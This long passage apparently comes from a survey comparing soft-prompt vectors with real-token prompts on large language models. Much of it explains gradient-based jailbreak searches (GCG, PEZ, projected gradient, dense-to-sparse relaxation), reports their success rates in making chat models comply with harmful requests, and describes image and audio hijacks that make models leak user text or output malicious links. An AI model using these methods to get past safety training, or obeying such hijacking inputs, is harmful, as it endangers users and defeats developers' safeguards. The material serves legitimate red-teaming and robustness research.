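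The nearest token can be informative when a vector's starting point is related to the task. *Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) trained one vector for each instruction, such as answering in French, and started each vector from the average embedding of the instruction's words. The nearest token to the vector for French was "French". This match may reflect the starting point more than what the vector learned.

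In *Are All Models Multimodal?*, Kielian, Dodhia and colleagues (2026) studied vectors that a small trained adapter produces from recorded speech and feeds into a language model in place of text. They compared these vectors with ordinary tokens by measuring how close each token is to its nearest neighbor in the vocabulary.

| Vectors | Nearest token | Cosine similarity to it |
|---|---|---|
| Invented word in the model OLMo | "thing", its starting point | 0.77 |
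| Ordinary tokens | another token | 0.55–0.63 |
| Steering vectors for languages | the name of the language | 0.44–0.52 |
| 256-vector soft prompts | the starting token, for 84–100% of vectors | 0.25–0.34 in five of six models |
| Speech vectors | no close match | 0.11–0.14 |

If a speech vector has a cosine similarity of 0.12 to its nearest token, even the best rescaled copy of that token accounts for only 0.12², or about 1.4%, of the vector's squared length. Rounding therefore discards nearly all of the vector. In Gemma 2, with 163,983 candidate tokens in 2,304 dimensions, the median similarity was 0.120 to 0.135. This is only slightly higher than the similarity of about 0.09 that a random vector would have to its nearest token if the tokens pointed in random directions.

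On the Gemma models, the speech vectors differ from token embeddings more in direction than in length. They were 1.02 to 1.12 times as long as the average token embedding, although on Qwen2.5 they were almost 13 times as long. Kielian and colleagues also found that speech vectors vary along different directions from tokens. The 64 directions that account for the most squared length in Gemma 2's token embeddings hold 27.9% of the embeddings' total, but only 5.4% to 7.2% of the speech vectors' total.

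Moving the vectors closer to tokens did not make them usable in a second model. Kielian and colleagues computed a linear map from one model's token embeddings to another's, then applied it to the speech vectors. One version of the map raised the vectors' similarity to their nearest tokens to between 0.42 and 0.63, about as high as for ordinary tokens, but the second model still could not transcribe the speech. When the vectors were mapped from Gemma 2 to Gemma 3, Gemma 3 made errors equal to 273% of the number of words spoken, which is possible because invented words also count as errors.

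A map trained on the speech vectors themselves kept them far from all tokens, with similarities of at most 0.16, and the error rate was 3.22%. This shows that a vector's similarity to tokens is a poor guide to whether a model can use it. The experiment did not test rounding, because the vectors were never converted to actual tokens and the receiving model was different.

Speech vectors may also be an extreme case, because they carry the details of a sound rather than an instruction. Rounding worked better in *Your Model Already Knows Don't Teach It, Learn to Ask It* (2026), which trained one to three vectors to help a model find objects in aerial, medical and other specialized images. Replacing each vector with its nearest text token or image patch kept most of the improvement. Fewer errors can combine when there are so few vectors. However, because image patches can't be typed, the result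 is only partly about text.

### Describing soft prompts in words

Rounding converts each vector separately into one token. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2024), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, object that a single vector may not have a meaning of its own. Their method, InSPEcT, has the model describe the whole soft prompt. It first runs the model on the soft prompt and records the internal vectors at one layer. It then runs the model on a list of example task descriptions that ends in blank positions, inserts the recorded vectors at those positions, and has the model continue the list.

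For soft prompts trained to classify text, this often produced accurate descriptions of the task, such as identifying whether a text is positive or negative. The descriptions were more accurate when the soft prompts performed better. Ramati and colleagues don't propose replacing the soft prompts with these descriptions, and an accurate description may not work as a prompt.

Kongsomjit, Goyal and Whitehill (2026), in *Learning to Translate from Soft to Hard LLM Prompts*, tested written descriptions of soft prompts as prompts themselves. They trained soft prompts of 20 vectors for several hundred language tasks, then trained a copy of Llama-3.1-8B to translate each soft prompt into the written instruction for its task. For each new task, they generated ten descriptions with the translator and kept the one that worked best on the training examples. They scored the model's answers by their overlap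 with the correct answers.

The soft prompts scored about 0.7 and the descriptions scored 0.22, roughly 32% as much. InSPEcT's descriptions reached 13%. The translator does extract some information, since 84% of its descriptions did at least as well as a generic prompt with no details about the task, though choosing the best of ten raised that figure.

The translator is not the main cause of the low score. On the training tasks, the original instructions scored only about 0.2, so a perfect translation would have done little better. Kongsomjit and colleagues trained the translator to say what the task is, but a soft prompt can also encode how to solve it. The soft prompt had also learned the exact form of the expected answers from 450 examples, and the overlap score penalizes correct answers in the wrong form. A longer token prompt that included some of those examples might close much of the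 gap, so the comparison doesn't establish a limit on how well text prompts can perform.

Descriptions worked far better for simple styles of answer. In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) trained a single vector as a new word for Gemma-3-4B, so that using the word in a request produced a particular style of answer, such as flattery or a single sentence. They then asked the model what the new word meant and used its reply in place of the word. The table shows how much of the gap between the model's normal answers and the training examples each method closed.

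| Style | Learned vector | Long description | Best single synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short text | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Average of all seven styles | 92% | 83% | 39% |

The long descriptions reproduced most of the behavior, but a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote them from the answers to twelve questions. Those answers could show the style as well as describe it, so Gemini may have inferred some descriptions from examples. The styles are also easy to put into words, and a person could just ask for one sentence.

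The single synonyms are harder to interpret. Gemma listed "lack" as a synonym for one vector trained to produce one-sentence answers. Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" cut its average reply from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the same request also shortened Gemini 2.5 Flash's replies. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms because they affect models in ways people wouldn't expect.

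Some of the other synonyms seem to describe the starting point instead. The vector for short text started from "accurate", and the model's synonyms for it were "exact", "precise", "accurate" and "identical". The vector for frequent use of "like" started from "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". None of these last four closed more than 5% of the difference. So a model's description of a vector can have the same weakness as the vector's nearest token.

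In *Your Model Already Knows*, the model, while using the learned vectors, described the objects it was detecting and then condensed its descriptions into one instruction. The instruction matched the best dedicated prompt search at 12.5 out of 100 on a detection measure. A handwritten prompt scored 11.3 and the learned vectors 14.2, so the instruction gained a little under half as much over the handwritten prompt as the vectors did. The model could also see the training images while writing, so some of what it wrote may have come from them rather than the vectors.

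Zhang and colleagues report the largest shortfall. Their soft prompt raised the accuracy of a 20-billion-parameter mathematics model from 76.5% to 89.7%, close to the 90.2% of the version trained by reinforcement learning. In a test on a mathematics model of the same family, they measured how far the output probabilities differed from those of the trained version. The soft prompt removed 86.8% of the difference, mainly by making the model check its intermediate results. Written instructions to check intermediate results removed at most 2.1%.

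That test is much stricter than the one Hewitt and colleagues used, because it compares the probabilities of individual tokens and not just a feature such as length. A model can follow an instruction to check its work in many ways, and only some resemble how the trained version writes. Zhang and colleagues also compared the soft prompt with a few written instructions, not with the best token prompt a search could find.

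## Comparisons of vector search with search over real tokens

Unlike rounding, a search over real tokens tries many prompts and keeps the one that works best. When it does worse than a vector search on the same target, the existence gap, the search gap or both could be responsible. We need to know how token searches work and where they fail to tell which.

Testing every prompt is feasible only for prompts of one or two tokens, so most searches use gradients. The gradient measures how fast the loss changes when each number in the input changes slightly. This suits vectors, which can move in small steps, but changing a token means jumping to another token's embedding, and even the nearest one may be far away. Some token searches therefore consider only real tokens and use the gradient to guess which swap would lower the loss. Others use relaxation, which allows vectors between token embeddings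 during the search but pushes the final result toward real tokens.

### Swapping one token at a time

Let e be the embedding of the current token at some position, L its loss, and g the gradient there. If token v takes its place, a linear estimate of the new loss is

L_v ≈ L + (e_v − e)·g.

A single backward pass through the model gives the gradient g at every position, and scoring the possible token swaps then takes only multiplication. For ten positions and 65,000 tokens, this ranks 650,000 swaps without running the model on any of them.

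The estimate is reliable only close to e, as the invented example from the rounding experiments shows. The example has three tokens, and its loss is (xy − 1)². If the current token is A, the gradient is (0, −2).

| Token | Embedding | Estimated loss | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| B | (0, 0.8) | −0.6 | 1 |
| C | (2, 0.5) | 0 | 0 |

The estimate ranks B first and gives it a negative loss, though a squared loss can't be negative. B is actually no better than A. A search that relies only on the estimate moves to B, while one that runs the model on the two top-ranked candidates finds C.

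Greedy coordinate gradient, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2023, lists promising replacement tokens for each position in the prompt, runs the model on a random selection of the resulting prompts, and keeps the best one. Because it changes one token at a time, it can miss a prompt that requires two changes if each change alone increases the loss.

### PEZ: rounded gradients, stored vectors

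Wen, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Hard Prompts Made Easy*, proposed a method called PEZ, which keeps a soft prompt in memory but never runs the model on it. Each step has three parts:

1. Round every stored vector to the nearest token embedding.
2. Run the model on the rounded prompt and compute the gradient there.
3. Use that gradient to update the stored vectors, leaving the rounded ones aside.

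After the last step, PEZ rounds once more and returns the tokens. Unlike one-shot rounding, it measures the loss on real tokens throughout.

Some earlier methods updated the rounded prompt itself and then rounded again. If an update is too small to bring a vector closer to a different token, rounding undoes it, and the next step repeats it. PEZ stores the unrounded vector, so small updates add up. In the example above, with a step size of 0.1, the stored vector starts at A's embedding, and its second coordinate increases by 0.2 per step. After six steps it is at (1, 1.2), where B is the nearest token. The gradient at B then moves it to (1.16, 1.2), where the nearest token is C and the loss is zero. With this step size, the earlier methods would never leave A. PEZ still isn't guaranteed to succeed, because it computes the gradient at the rounded vector but applies it to the stored one.

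Wen and colleagues first used PEZ to describe images. They searched for eight-token prompts that matched a given image according to CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image. They then gave these prompts to the image generator Stable Diffusion and measured how closely its pictures resembled the original. On four image collections, the token prompts scored 0.60 to 0.71, while soft prompts scored 0.41 to 0.55.

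The search optimized the CLIP score, but the test used pictures from a different model, and the soft prompts carried over poorly. Similarly, adding tokens to the token prompts kept improving the CLIP score, but the generated pictures were best at around 16 tokens. The soft prompts' poor results don't show that token prompts can reach anything soft prompts can't, since every token prompt is also a soft prompt.

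Wen and colleagues also compared the two kinds of prompt on text classification with GPT-2 Large, and here the training objective matched the test. The table gives accuracy for the best of several token searches, each with ten tokens.

| Task | No learned prompt | Best token search | Soft prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2: film reviews | 80.8% | 88.3% | 93.4% |
| AGNews: news topics | 58.3% | 77.1% | 92.8% |
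| Amazon: product reviews | not reported | 87.8% | 94.7% |

The token prompts achieved 60% of the soft prompts' gain on SST-2 and 54% on AGNews. On the two review tasks, the token methods differed by less than one percentage point. This may be because no ten-token prompt can do much better, or because the methods share a weakness, since they all round to the nearest token and follow similar gradients.

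The difference was smaller with little training data. With four labeled news items per topic and a three-token prompt at the end of the text, PEZ reached 74.2% and soft prompts 79.9%. This is consistent with soft prompts using their extra capacity to store what they learn from many examples, although the length and position of the prompt also changed.

### Mixtures of tokens

A different relaxation gives each position V weights, one for each token in the vocabulary. The weights are nonnegative and sum to one, and the model receives the weighted average of the token embeddings. Putting all the weight on one token gives that token's ordinary embedding, and the search can move gradually from one token to another by shifting weight between them.

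Mixtures cover less space than soft prompts. In the three-token example, all mixtures lie in the triangle with corners A, B and C. The free optimizer found (1, 1), which is outside the triangle, and the only point in the triangle with a loss of zero is C. But a mixture can succeed even when no single token does. If the only tokens are the numbers 0 and 1 and the loss is (x − ½)², an equal mixture has a loss of zero, while each token has a loss of 0.25. The search therefore has to favor single tokens to some degree.

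Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2024), in *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent*, push the weights at each position toward a single token after every gradient step. One correction makes the weights nonnegative and sum to one again, which sets many of them to zero. Another moves them away from even mixtures. They also build a real prompt from the token with the largest weight at each position, test it, and keep the best prompt found so far.

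The method was used to make chat models begin answering requests they would normally refuse. On Vicuna, it succeeded on 87% of requests within a minute of computing time per request. Greedy coordinate gradient reached 83%, and GBDA, an older relaxation that does not push toward single tokens, reached 40%. These rates were measured by searching the replies for refusal phrases, so they may be too high.

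In one run, the method narrowed the choice at each position from about 65,000 tokens to about ten. With 20 positions, that would still leave 10^20 possible prompts. Geisler and colleagues note that good token prompts seem much harder to find than good mixtures, and that finding them sometimes took many steps.

Hu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient LLM Jailbreak via Adaptive Dense-to-sparse Constrained Optimization*, explain that the last step is hard because an unrestricted search usually ends on mixtures of many tokens. Replacing such a mixture with its highest-weighted token changes the input a lot and sharply raises the loss. They therefore limit the number of tokens in a mixture and tighten that limit as the model gets more of the target text right. They compared this method with fixed limits, using 520 harmful requests, and the table shows how often the resulting token prompts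 worked.

| Tokens allowed in each mixture | Vicuna | Llama 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63.1% | 29.0% |
| 2 | 98.8% | 62.3% |
| 3 | 98.5% | 0.0% |
| Limit tightens during the search | 99.8% | 96.2% |

All four versions had to end on real tokens, so the differences between them reflect only the search. For at least 67% of the requests, the search limited to single tokens missed a token prompt that worked on Llama 2. Passing through in-between vectors helped find these prompts, but when each mixture kept three tokens throughout the search, the conversion to real tokens always failed.

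Even a prompt of real tokens may be impossible to type, because the tokenizer might split its text into different tokens. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same relaxation as Geisler and colleagues. It picks the tokens with the largest weights, then converts them to text and back into tokens, so that the search tests what the model would receive if someone typed the prompt.

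### Probability distributions as targets

Wang and colleagues ran both kinds of search on the same target distributions for the next token. Each prompt had five positions, filled with free vectors, real tokens or a mix of the two. They compared the three types of prompt on Llama-3.2-1B, using KL divergence to measure the remaining distance to the target.

The targets were sorted by entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is. It is zero when one token has all the probability and reaches its maximum, log V, when all V tokens are equally likely. Soft prompts generally came closer to the targets than token prompts, and mixed prompts improved as more of their positions held vectors. But even soft prompts missed many targets of medium entropy. As entropy increased, the error started small, rose to a peak and then fell. Models with random weights showed the same pattern, so training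 can't be the cause.

The softmax bottleneck is a likely cause of soft prompts' failures on these targets. Llama-3.2-1B can vary its 128,256 logits in at most 2,048 dimensions. If the target's logits are random, on average only about 1.6% (2,048/128,256) of their squared length lies within those dimensions. A distribution that is nearly uniform or dominated by one token is much easier to imitate. Wang and colleagues also found that medium-entropy targets became easier when a few tokens had far more probability than the rest. The bottleneck applies equally to vectors and tokens, so these failures aren't evidence of how the two differ.

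Counting does show a difference between tokens and vectors. Five tokens can produce at most about 10^25 distributions, while distinguishing two settings in each of 2,048 dimensions takes 2^2,048 distributions, or about 10^616. If five vectors can reach even a modest fraction of these, almost all of the distributions they reach lie in the existence gap. Wang and colleagues' comparison may also include a search gap, because their token search replaces each token with the one that has the lowest linear estimate, the same rule that picks B in the three-token example.

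They also tried targets known to be reachable, which they made by feeding the model random tokens and recording its output distribution. Token search came closer to these targets than to artificial ones with the same entropy. If the original prompt was no longer than five tokens, a perfect token prompt exists, so any remaining error is a failure of the search.

These targets were probably easier partly because of the typical shape of a model's output, which has a few likely tokens and a long tail. The existence of a matching prompt doesn't fully explain the advantage, because soft prompts also did better on the model's distributions after Wang and colleagues randomly reassigned the probabilities to different tokens, and on distributions from other models.

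### Making a model answer in German

In *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, Akar (2026) compared how well 20 vectors and 20 tokens could make small chat models answer English questions in German, a behavior that is easy to check. Akar first built a steering vector from the average difference between a model's internal states on German and English examples. Adding this vector to the states just before the reply usually makes the model answer in German.

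Both searches then looked for a suffix to the question that would produce the same internal states without steering. The token search used greedy coordinate gradient with a new loss, the squared distance to the steered states. The vector search minimized the same loss by gradient descent. Akar ran each search separately for 30 questions and counted an answer as a success if a language detector labeled it German and it was not just repetition. The strength in the table is the number that multiplies the steering vector.

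| Model | Strength | 20 vectors | 20 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 1 | 96.7% | 53.3% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1 | 93.3% | 80.0% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 2 | 93.3% | 86.7% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 2 | 70.0% | 96.7% |

At strength 1, vectors did much better than tokens on Gemma, and Akar concludes that searching over discrete tokens is a limitation. At strength 2, the difference on Gemma was only two questions out of 30, and tokens did better on Qwen because the soft prompts often led to empty answers. Akar suggests that the stronger target pushed Qwen's internal states to extreme values.

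The existence gap can explain little of the difference at strength 1. The strength changes the search's objective, but the desired behavior is an answer in German at both strengths. On Gemma, the search found working suffixes for 26 of the 30 questions at strength 2 but only 16 at strength 1, so at least ten questions had a working 20-token suffix that the search at strength 1 missed. Running Gemma at higher numerical precision raised the number of questions with working suffixes at strength 1 from 16 to 21, although Akar notes that the result varies about this much between random seeds.

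The choice of loss mattered even more. When Akar had greedy coordinate gradient target a fixed German opening sentence instead of the steered states, its success rate on Gemma fell from 86.7% to 36.7%, with the same number of tokens and steps. A low success rate for token prompts can therefore result from a poorly chosen loss as well as from a poor search.

Rounding the soft prompts to their nearest tokens gave no German answers, even though token search found many working suffixes of the same length. This is direct evidence that a working token prompt can exist even when rounding fails.

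Akar also searched for a single suffix that would work for many questions. On 30 new questions, the suffix from token search succeeded with Gemma 73.3% of the time. In another run, GPT-5.5 rewrote the unreadable suffix as fluent text halfway through, and the search then continued. This raised success to 96.7%, although the final distance to the steered states was nearly the same. The behavior therefore does not require closely matching those states, and the plain search had missed a much better prompt.

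### Reaching a chosen next token

Bhargava and colleagues measured how often a short token prompt can force a particular next token. They placed up to ten tokens before Wikipedia excerpts of 8 to 32 tokens and checked whether the target became the model's most likely next token. For prompts of one to three tokens, they built the prompt backward, choosing the best token at each step. If that failed, they ran greedy coordinate gradient with four, six, eight and finally ten tokens.

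| Target | Falcon-7B | Llama-7B | Falcon-40B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The actual next token in the excerpt | 97.2% | 98.6% | 97.0% |
| The 75 tokens the model considers most likely | 89.4% | 85.5% | 85.7% |
| Any vocabulary token, chosen at random | 46.4% | not tested | not tested |

The actual next token is an easy target because a good language model usually gives it a fairly high probability. Random tokens are a better test of how much a prompt can change a model's output, and the search found prompts that made 286 of 616 random tokens the most likely next token. A token's initial probability was a poor predictor of how long a prompt it needed. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely with four prompt tokens or fewer.

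The search missed more than half of the random targets, but this does not show that they are unreachable. For each prompt length from four tokens up, it tested about 26,000 candidates, whereas Falcon's vocabulary allows about 10^48 prompts of ten tokens. Bhargava and colleagues tried the whole vocabulary only for one-token prompts, so a failed search rules out every prompt only at that length.

The ten-token limit also affects the results. For the actual next tokens, the share of targets not reached shrank roughly exponentially as the permitted length grew. A longer prompt might reach many of the random targets without any search if it contained the excerpt followed by the target token, since language models tend to continue a repeated passage in the same way. Most of these excerpts are too long for such a prompt to fit into ten tokens.

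Bhargava and colleagues also prove that some outputs are truly unreachable, but only for a single attention layer. Suppose k prompt vectors stand before a fixed text. At each position of the text, the layer averages contributions from the prompt and the text. To produce a target vector y exactly, the prompt must cancel the part of the text's contribution that is perpendicular to y. Let r be the length of this part when there is no prompt. Then y is unreachable if, at any position,

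r > k · e^α · σ · M / G.

Here M is the largest length a prompt vector may have, σ is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a vector, e^α is an upper bound on the attention weight of one prompt vector before normalization, and G is the total weight the text itself receives. Each prompt vector can cancel only a limited amount, so the threshold grows with k. The proof covers all vectors up to length M, whether or not they correspond to tokens, so it sets a limit for both kinds of prompt and doesn't establish a gap between them.

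For whole models, researchers can interpret a failed search by measuring how often the same method finds prompts known to exist.

### Tests with a known solution

In *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) tried to make three models produce toxic phrases of one to three tokens by inserting up to 30 tokens into a conversation. They compared ARCA, which swaps tokens, with GBDA, an older method that searches over mixtures of tokens. On Vicuna, which had safety training, ARCA succeeded in at most 8% of cases and GBDA in at most 1%. On GPT-2, which had none, ARCA succeeded in 84% of cases when the inserted tokens came after the user's question.

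The low rates on Vicuna could mean that its training had made it robust or that the attacks were weak. To find out, Carlini and colleagues built test cases that were certain to have a solution:

1. Take a piece of text from Wikipedia, such as one that ends in "Barack".
2. Put many different token sequences in front of it, either all those of a given length or a million random ones, and record GPT-2's next token each time.
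3. Choose a token that appears only about once in a million tries. After "Barack", the next token is nearly always "Obama", but "The first name [" in front might make it a closing bracket.
4. Ask the attack to find any sequence of the same length that produces this rare token.

The target tokens were harmless. At least one working prompt was known for each, so every failure meant that the search had missed a prompt that existed. The tests allowed between 2 and 20 tokens, and Carlini and colleagues then repeated them with two, five and ten times as many.

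| Tokens allowed | Solved by ARCA | Solved by GBDA |
|---|---|---|
| Original number | 11.1% | 3.1% |
| Twice as many | 14.6% | 6.2% |
| Five times as many | 25.8% | 8.8% |
| Ten times as many | 30.6% | 9.5% |

Even random guessing could do better, given enough tries. If one prompt in a million works, a million new random prompts have a 63% chance of including at least one that does. If the probability that no solution exists starts at 50%, and a search that finds only 11% of existing solutions fails, that probability rises to only 53%, by the same calculation as for hidden capabilities.

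The tests are a limited guide to attacks on safety training. They used only GPT-2, because trying a million prompts on a larger model would have taken too much compute. They also cover only outputs that random prompts can produce. A prompt that makes a chat model comply with a harmful request may be far rarer than the prompts in these tests, or easier to find because the loss decreases more smoothly toward it. Carlini and colleagues expected attacks that failed on GPT-2 to do no better on models with safety training.

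Carlini and colleagues then attacked models that accept images. An image encoder and a small adapter turn the picture into vectors, which the language model receives alongside the text. They adjusted the pixels by gradient descent to make a toxic phrase more probable. The attack succeeded every time on all four versions they tested. When the image started as random noise, the changes needed to attack LLaVA were only about a fifth to a third as large as those needed for the other systems.

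The most informative comparison is with MiniGPT-4, which contains Vicuna with its weights unchanged. Token attacks on Vicuna's safety training failed at least 92% of the time, while image attacks always succeeded. Some input vectors can therefore make Vicuna produce toxic phrases, even when they come from an image encoder and are more constrained than a soft prompt.

Carlini and colleagues conjectured that better searches would find text with an effect similar to that of the vectors, because the vectors worked and the text searches of the time missed known solutions. Neither fact implies that such text exists, since vectors can reach states that no token prompt produces. But the target was a short phrase, and the number of possible 30-token prompts gives no reason to think that 30 tokens are too few to select one.

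### How much better searches have found

Later token attacks confirmed the conjecture for several open chat models. In tests by Hu and colleagues, greedy coordinate gradient made a newer version of Vicuna comply with 99.4% of the 520 harmful requests. The targets and scoring differ from those of Carlini and colleagues, so the rise from 8% doesn't measure progress in search alone, but the result shows that suitable token prompts exist.

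Soft prompts and token attacks have been tested on Llama 2 with the same 520 requests. Greedy coordinate gradient, which searches over tokens, succeeded on 53.8% of them, which could have looked like partial robustness at the time. The relaxation by Hu and colleagues, followed by a short run of token swapping, reached 96.5% with 20 tokens. Schwinn and colleagues had reported 96.7% for individual attacks with five free vectors and 100% with twenty, under a more lenient test that searched for refusal phrases. So for this model and these requests, almost all of the difference between vectors and tokens came from weaker search over tokens, and better search has nearly closed it.

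Exact strings are harder, because the model must reproduce every token. Hu and colleagues tested 574 harmful sentences, again with 20-token prompts.

| Model | Token swapping alone | Relaxation alone | Relaxation, then swapping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 41.3% | 32.6% | 75.4% |
| Vicuna | 90.6% | 99.0% | 100% |
| Zephyr | 52.4% | 92.9% | 98.4% |

The combined method used about two thirds as much compute as token swapping alone. Token swapping missed working prompts for at least 34% of the sentences on Llama 2 and 46% on Zephyr. Either gap could account for the remaining quarter of the sentences on Llama 2. These sentences are ordinary English, which a model can partly predict, so the results don't conflict with the counting limits for random strings.

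An attack's failure rate can be misleading. On a version of Zephyr trained against token attacks, greedy coordinate gradient succeeded on none of 200 requests, but the combined method succeeded on 26.5%.

More recent experiments show that standard token searches still miss token sequences that work better. When Akar searched for suffixes that suppress refusals, doubling the number of steps raised the share of harmful requests that Qwen3-1.7B answered from 40.9% to 54.5%, and that Gemma-2-2B answered from 27.3% to 31.8%. The test had only 22 requests, so the increase on Gemma amounts to one more success. Adding the steering vector directly to Gemma worked on 50% of requests. Akar didn't run soft prompts on this task, so it is unclear how much of the remaining difference they could close.

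Gradient-based token searches need access to a model's weights, as vector searches do, but the resulting prompts can be tried on other models. Hu and colleagues optimized token prompts on two versions of Vicuna, then tried them on two closed OpenAI models. The prompts succeeded on 90% of requests with GPT-3.5 and 52% with GPT-4. Transfer is unreliable, though. Akar found a refusal-suppressing suffix on Gemma-2-2B that worked on 45.5% of the requests it was optimized on, but on none of them with the larger Gemma-2-9B.

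## Systems that accept vectors, images or audio as well as text

Whether a vector attack threatens a deployed model depends on what an outsider can feed into it.

| What an outsider can set | Example | Which reachability describes the risk |
|---|---|---|
| Text | a chat website | discrete, and only for prompts that someone can type |
| Text plus images or audio | an assistant that reads screenshots | partly continuous, limited to vectors that some image or sound produces |
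| Input vectors | a server that accepts embeddings | continuous |
| Everything | a model with public weights | continuous, and the outsider can also change the weights |

The same model can fall into several rows. If a company runs an open model behind a chat box, outsiders can only type text into the company's copy, but they can download the same weights and use their own computers to search for attacks.

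### Public weights

The harm that full access allows depends partly on how capable open models are. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares public models on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

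Other measures give longer delays. The research institute Epoch AI puts the average delay since January 2026 at four months. Barry puts it at six to seven months for hacking skills, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis from mid-2026, found a gap of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones. The private figure may be the better guide, since developers can't tune a model to questions they haven't seen. By these estimates, anyone can run vector attacks on models about as capable as the best closed models of three to ten months ago.

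Access to a model's embeddings generally adds little for someone who runs a private copy, because that person can also fine-tune the model. Fine-tuning taught Petrov and colleagues' small transformers a task that no prefix could, and it was especially good at restoring unlearned knowledge in Che and colleagues' tests. Schwinn and colleagues' soft prompts removed refusals with less computation than fine-tuning, but fine-tuning already made that kind of misuse possible.

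The objection fails when someone other than the attacker runs the model. An attacker can't fine-tune the copy on a company's server, but can use the public weights to design an input for it. Bailey, Ong and colleagues (2023) point out in *Image Hijacks* that many applications run on open models. The application determines whether the attack has to be text, an image or vectors.

Light fine-tuning by the company may not help much. In *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on three datasets and compared 13 versions. Soft prompts of 80 vectors optimized on one version often worked just as well on the others. Soft prompts almost never carried over between independently developed models with the same vector size.

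### From pixels and sound to vectors

In a typical vision-language model, which accepts pictures as well as text, an image encoder cuts the picture into small patches and computes a vector for each. An adapter then converts these vectors to the size that the language model uses. Audio models work in a similar way, with short stretches of sound instead of patches.

Training makes these vectors useful to the language model, but nothing forces them to lie near any token's vector, and the speech vectors that Kielian and colleagues measured did not lie near one. Each step from pixel to vector is differentiable, so someone with the weights can compute gradients with respect to the pixels. Carlini and colleagues used these gradients to make Vicuna produce toxic phrases that token attacks rarely elicited.

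The encoder limits which vectors an attacker can produce. LLaVA, an open model that Bailey and colleagues attacked, uses an encoder that divides a picture of 224 × 224 pixels into 256 patches of 14 × 14 pixels. With Llama 2 13B as the language model, each patch becomes a vector of 5,120 numbers, so the whole picture becomes about 1.3 million numbers. The encoder computes them all from 150,528 color values, so pictures can produce only a small fraction of the possible soft prompts of that length.

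Bailey and colleagues tried to make a picture's vectors match the embeddings of a chosen text, but they couldn't get close enough to affect the model's behavior. An earlier study had failed in the same way. Bailey and colleagues then optimized the picture for the model's output instead, which worked.

### Images that control an open model

Bailey and colleagues kept LLaVA's weights fixed and adjusted an image's pixels until the model gave the kind of reply they wanted to many different requests, then tested each image on new requests. One attack made the model output a fixed sentence with a link to a malicious website. Another made it write a command that would email the user's text to the attacker. A third made it comply with harmful requests, and a fourth made it answer as if the Eiffel Tower stood in Rome.

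The table shows success rates by the maximum change allowed to each color value in the original picture, on a scale from 0 to 255. The last row shows attacks that used text without a picture. The text was 32 tokens found by greedy coordinate gradient for the first three aims and a written instruction for the false fact.

| Largest change | Fixed sentence | Emailed text | Harmful requests | False fact |
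|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 0% | 8% | 0% |
| 4 | 94% | 80% | 76% | 0% |
| 8 | 99% | 73% | 92% | 5% |
| 32 | 100% | 96% | 90% | 40% |
| No limit | 100% | 100% | 64% | 85% |
| Text | 13.5% | 0% | 82% | 100% |

Changing each color value by at most 4 is barely visible, yet it was enough for three of the attacks. A limit of 2 still leaves about five options per color value, or some 350,000 bits in total, while the fixed sentence is only about a dozen tokens long, so the failures at that limit don't come from a shortage of possible pictures. Either such small changes have too little effect on the encoder's output, or the search missed pictures that work. Removing the limit made the attack on harmful requests less effective. Bailey and colleagues suspect overfitting, since the model tended to repeat the opening from the training target without answering the request.

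Bailey and colleagues conclude that text attacks are weaker than image attacks, but their table doesn't show that images can produce behaviors that no text can. The optimized text usually made LLaVA write the fixed sentence, but these attempts counted as failures because the model added more text after it. For the false fact, a plain instruction did better than any picture. The comparison was probably also uneven. They used 32 tokens for the text attack because they thought LLaVA turns a picture into 32 vectors, but the patch size implies 256.

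The images are dangerous mainly because someone other than the user can supply them. A user would probably notice a strange paragraph on a web page, but not small changes to a photograph. An attacker who controls only part of the screen can also succeed. When a patch covering 7% of the picture stayed in one place, it made the model produce the fixed sentence in 95% of cases. A patch that could appear anywhere had to cover about half of the picture to work reliably.

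Compression can destroy small changes to an image, because formats such as JPEG discard fine detail. In Bailey and colleagues' tests, the movable patches survived strong JPEG compression and added noise, which may be because they contained recognizable objects and letters. None of the images had been optimized to withstand compression, so an attacker who optimized for it could probably do better.

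Audio attacks face similar obstacles. *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World* (2025) made the open model Qwen2-Audio output "Hey Qwen" in every trial, even when it was instructed to ignore background noise. *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* (2025) hid attacks in recordings of harmless speech, and five listeners understood the words in all 66 clips. The attack survived AAC compression and moderate noise, but MP3 compression and resampling to 8 kHz, roughly telephone quality, weakened it considerably on Qwen models. The main tests fed the sound file directly to the model, which is easier than playing it in a room.

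### Transfer to closed models

Developers of closed models don't give outsiders the gradients, but attackers can optimize a picture on open models and hope that it also works on a closed one. For pictures that carry hidden instructions, this has mostly failed even between open models. Bailey and colleagues trained one picture on two models at once, and it made them output a fixed sentence in 99.8% and 80.6% of cases, but it never worked on a third model.

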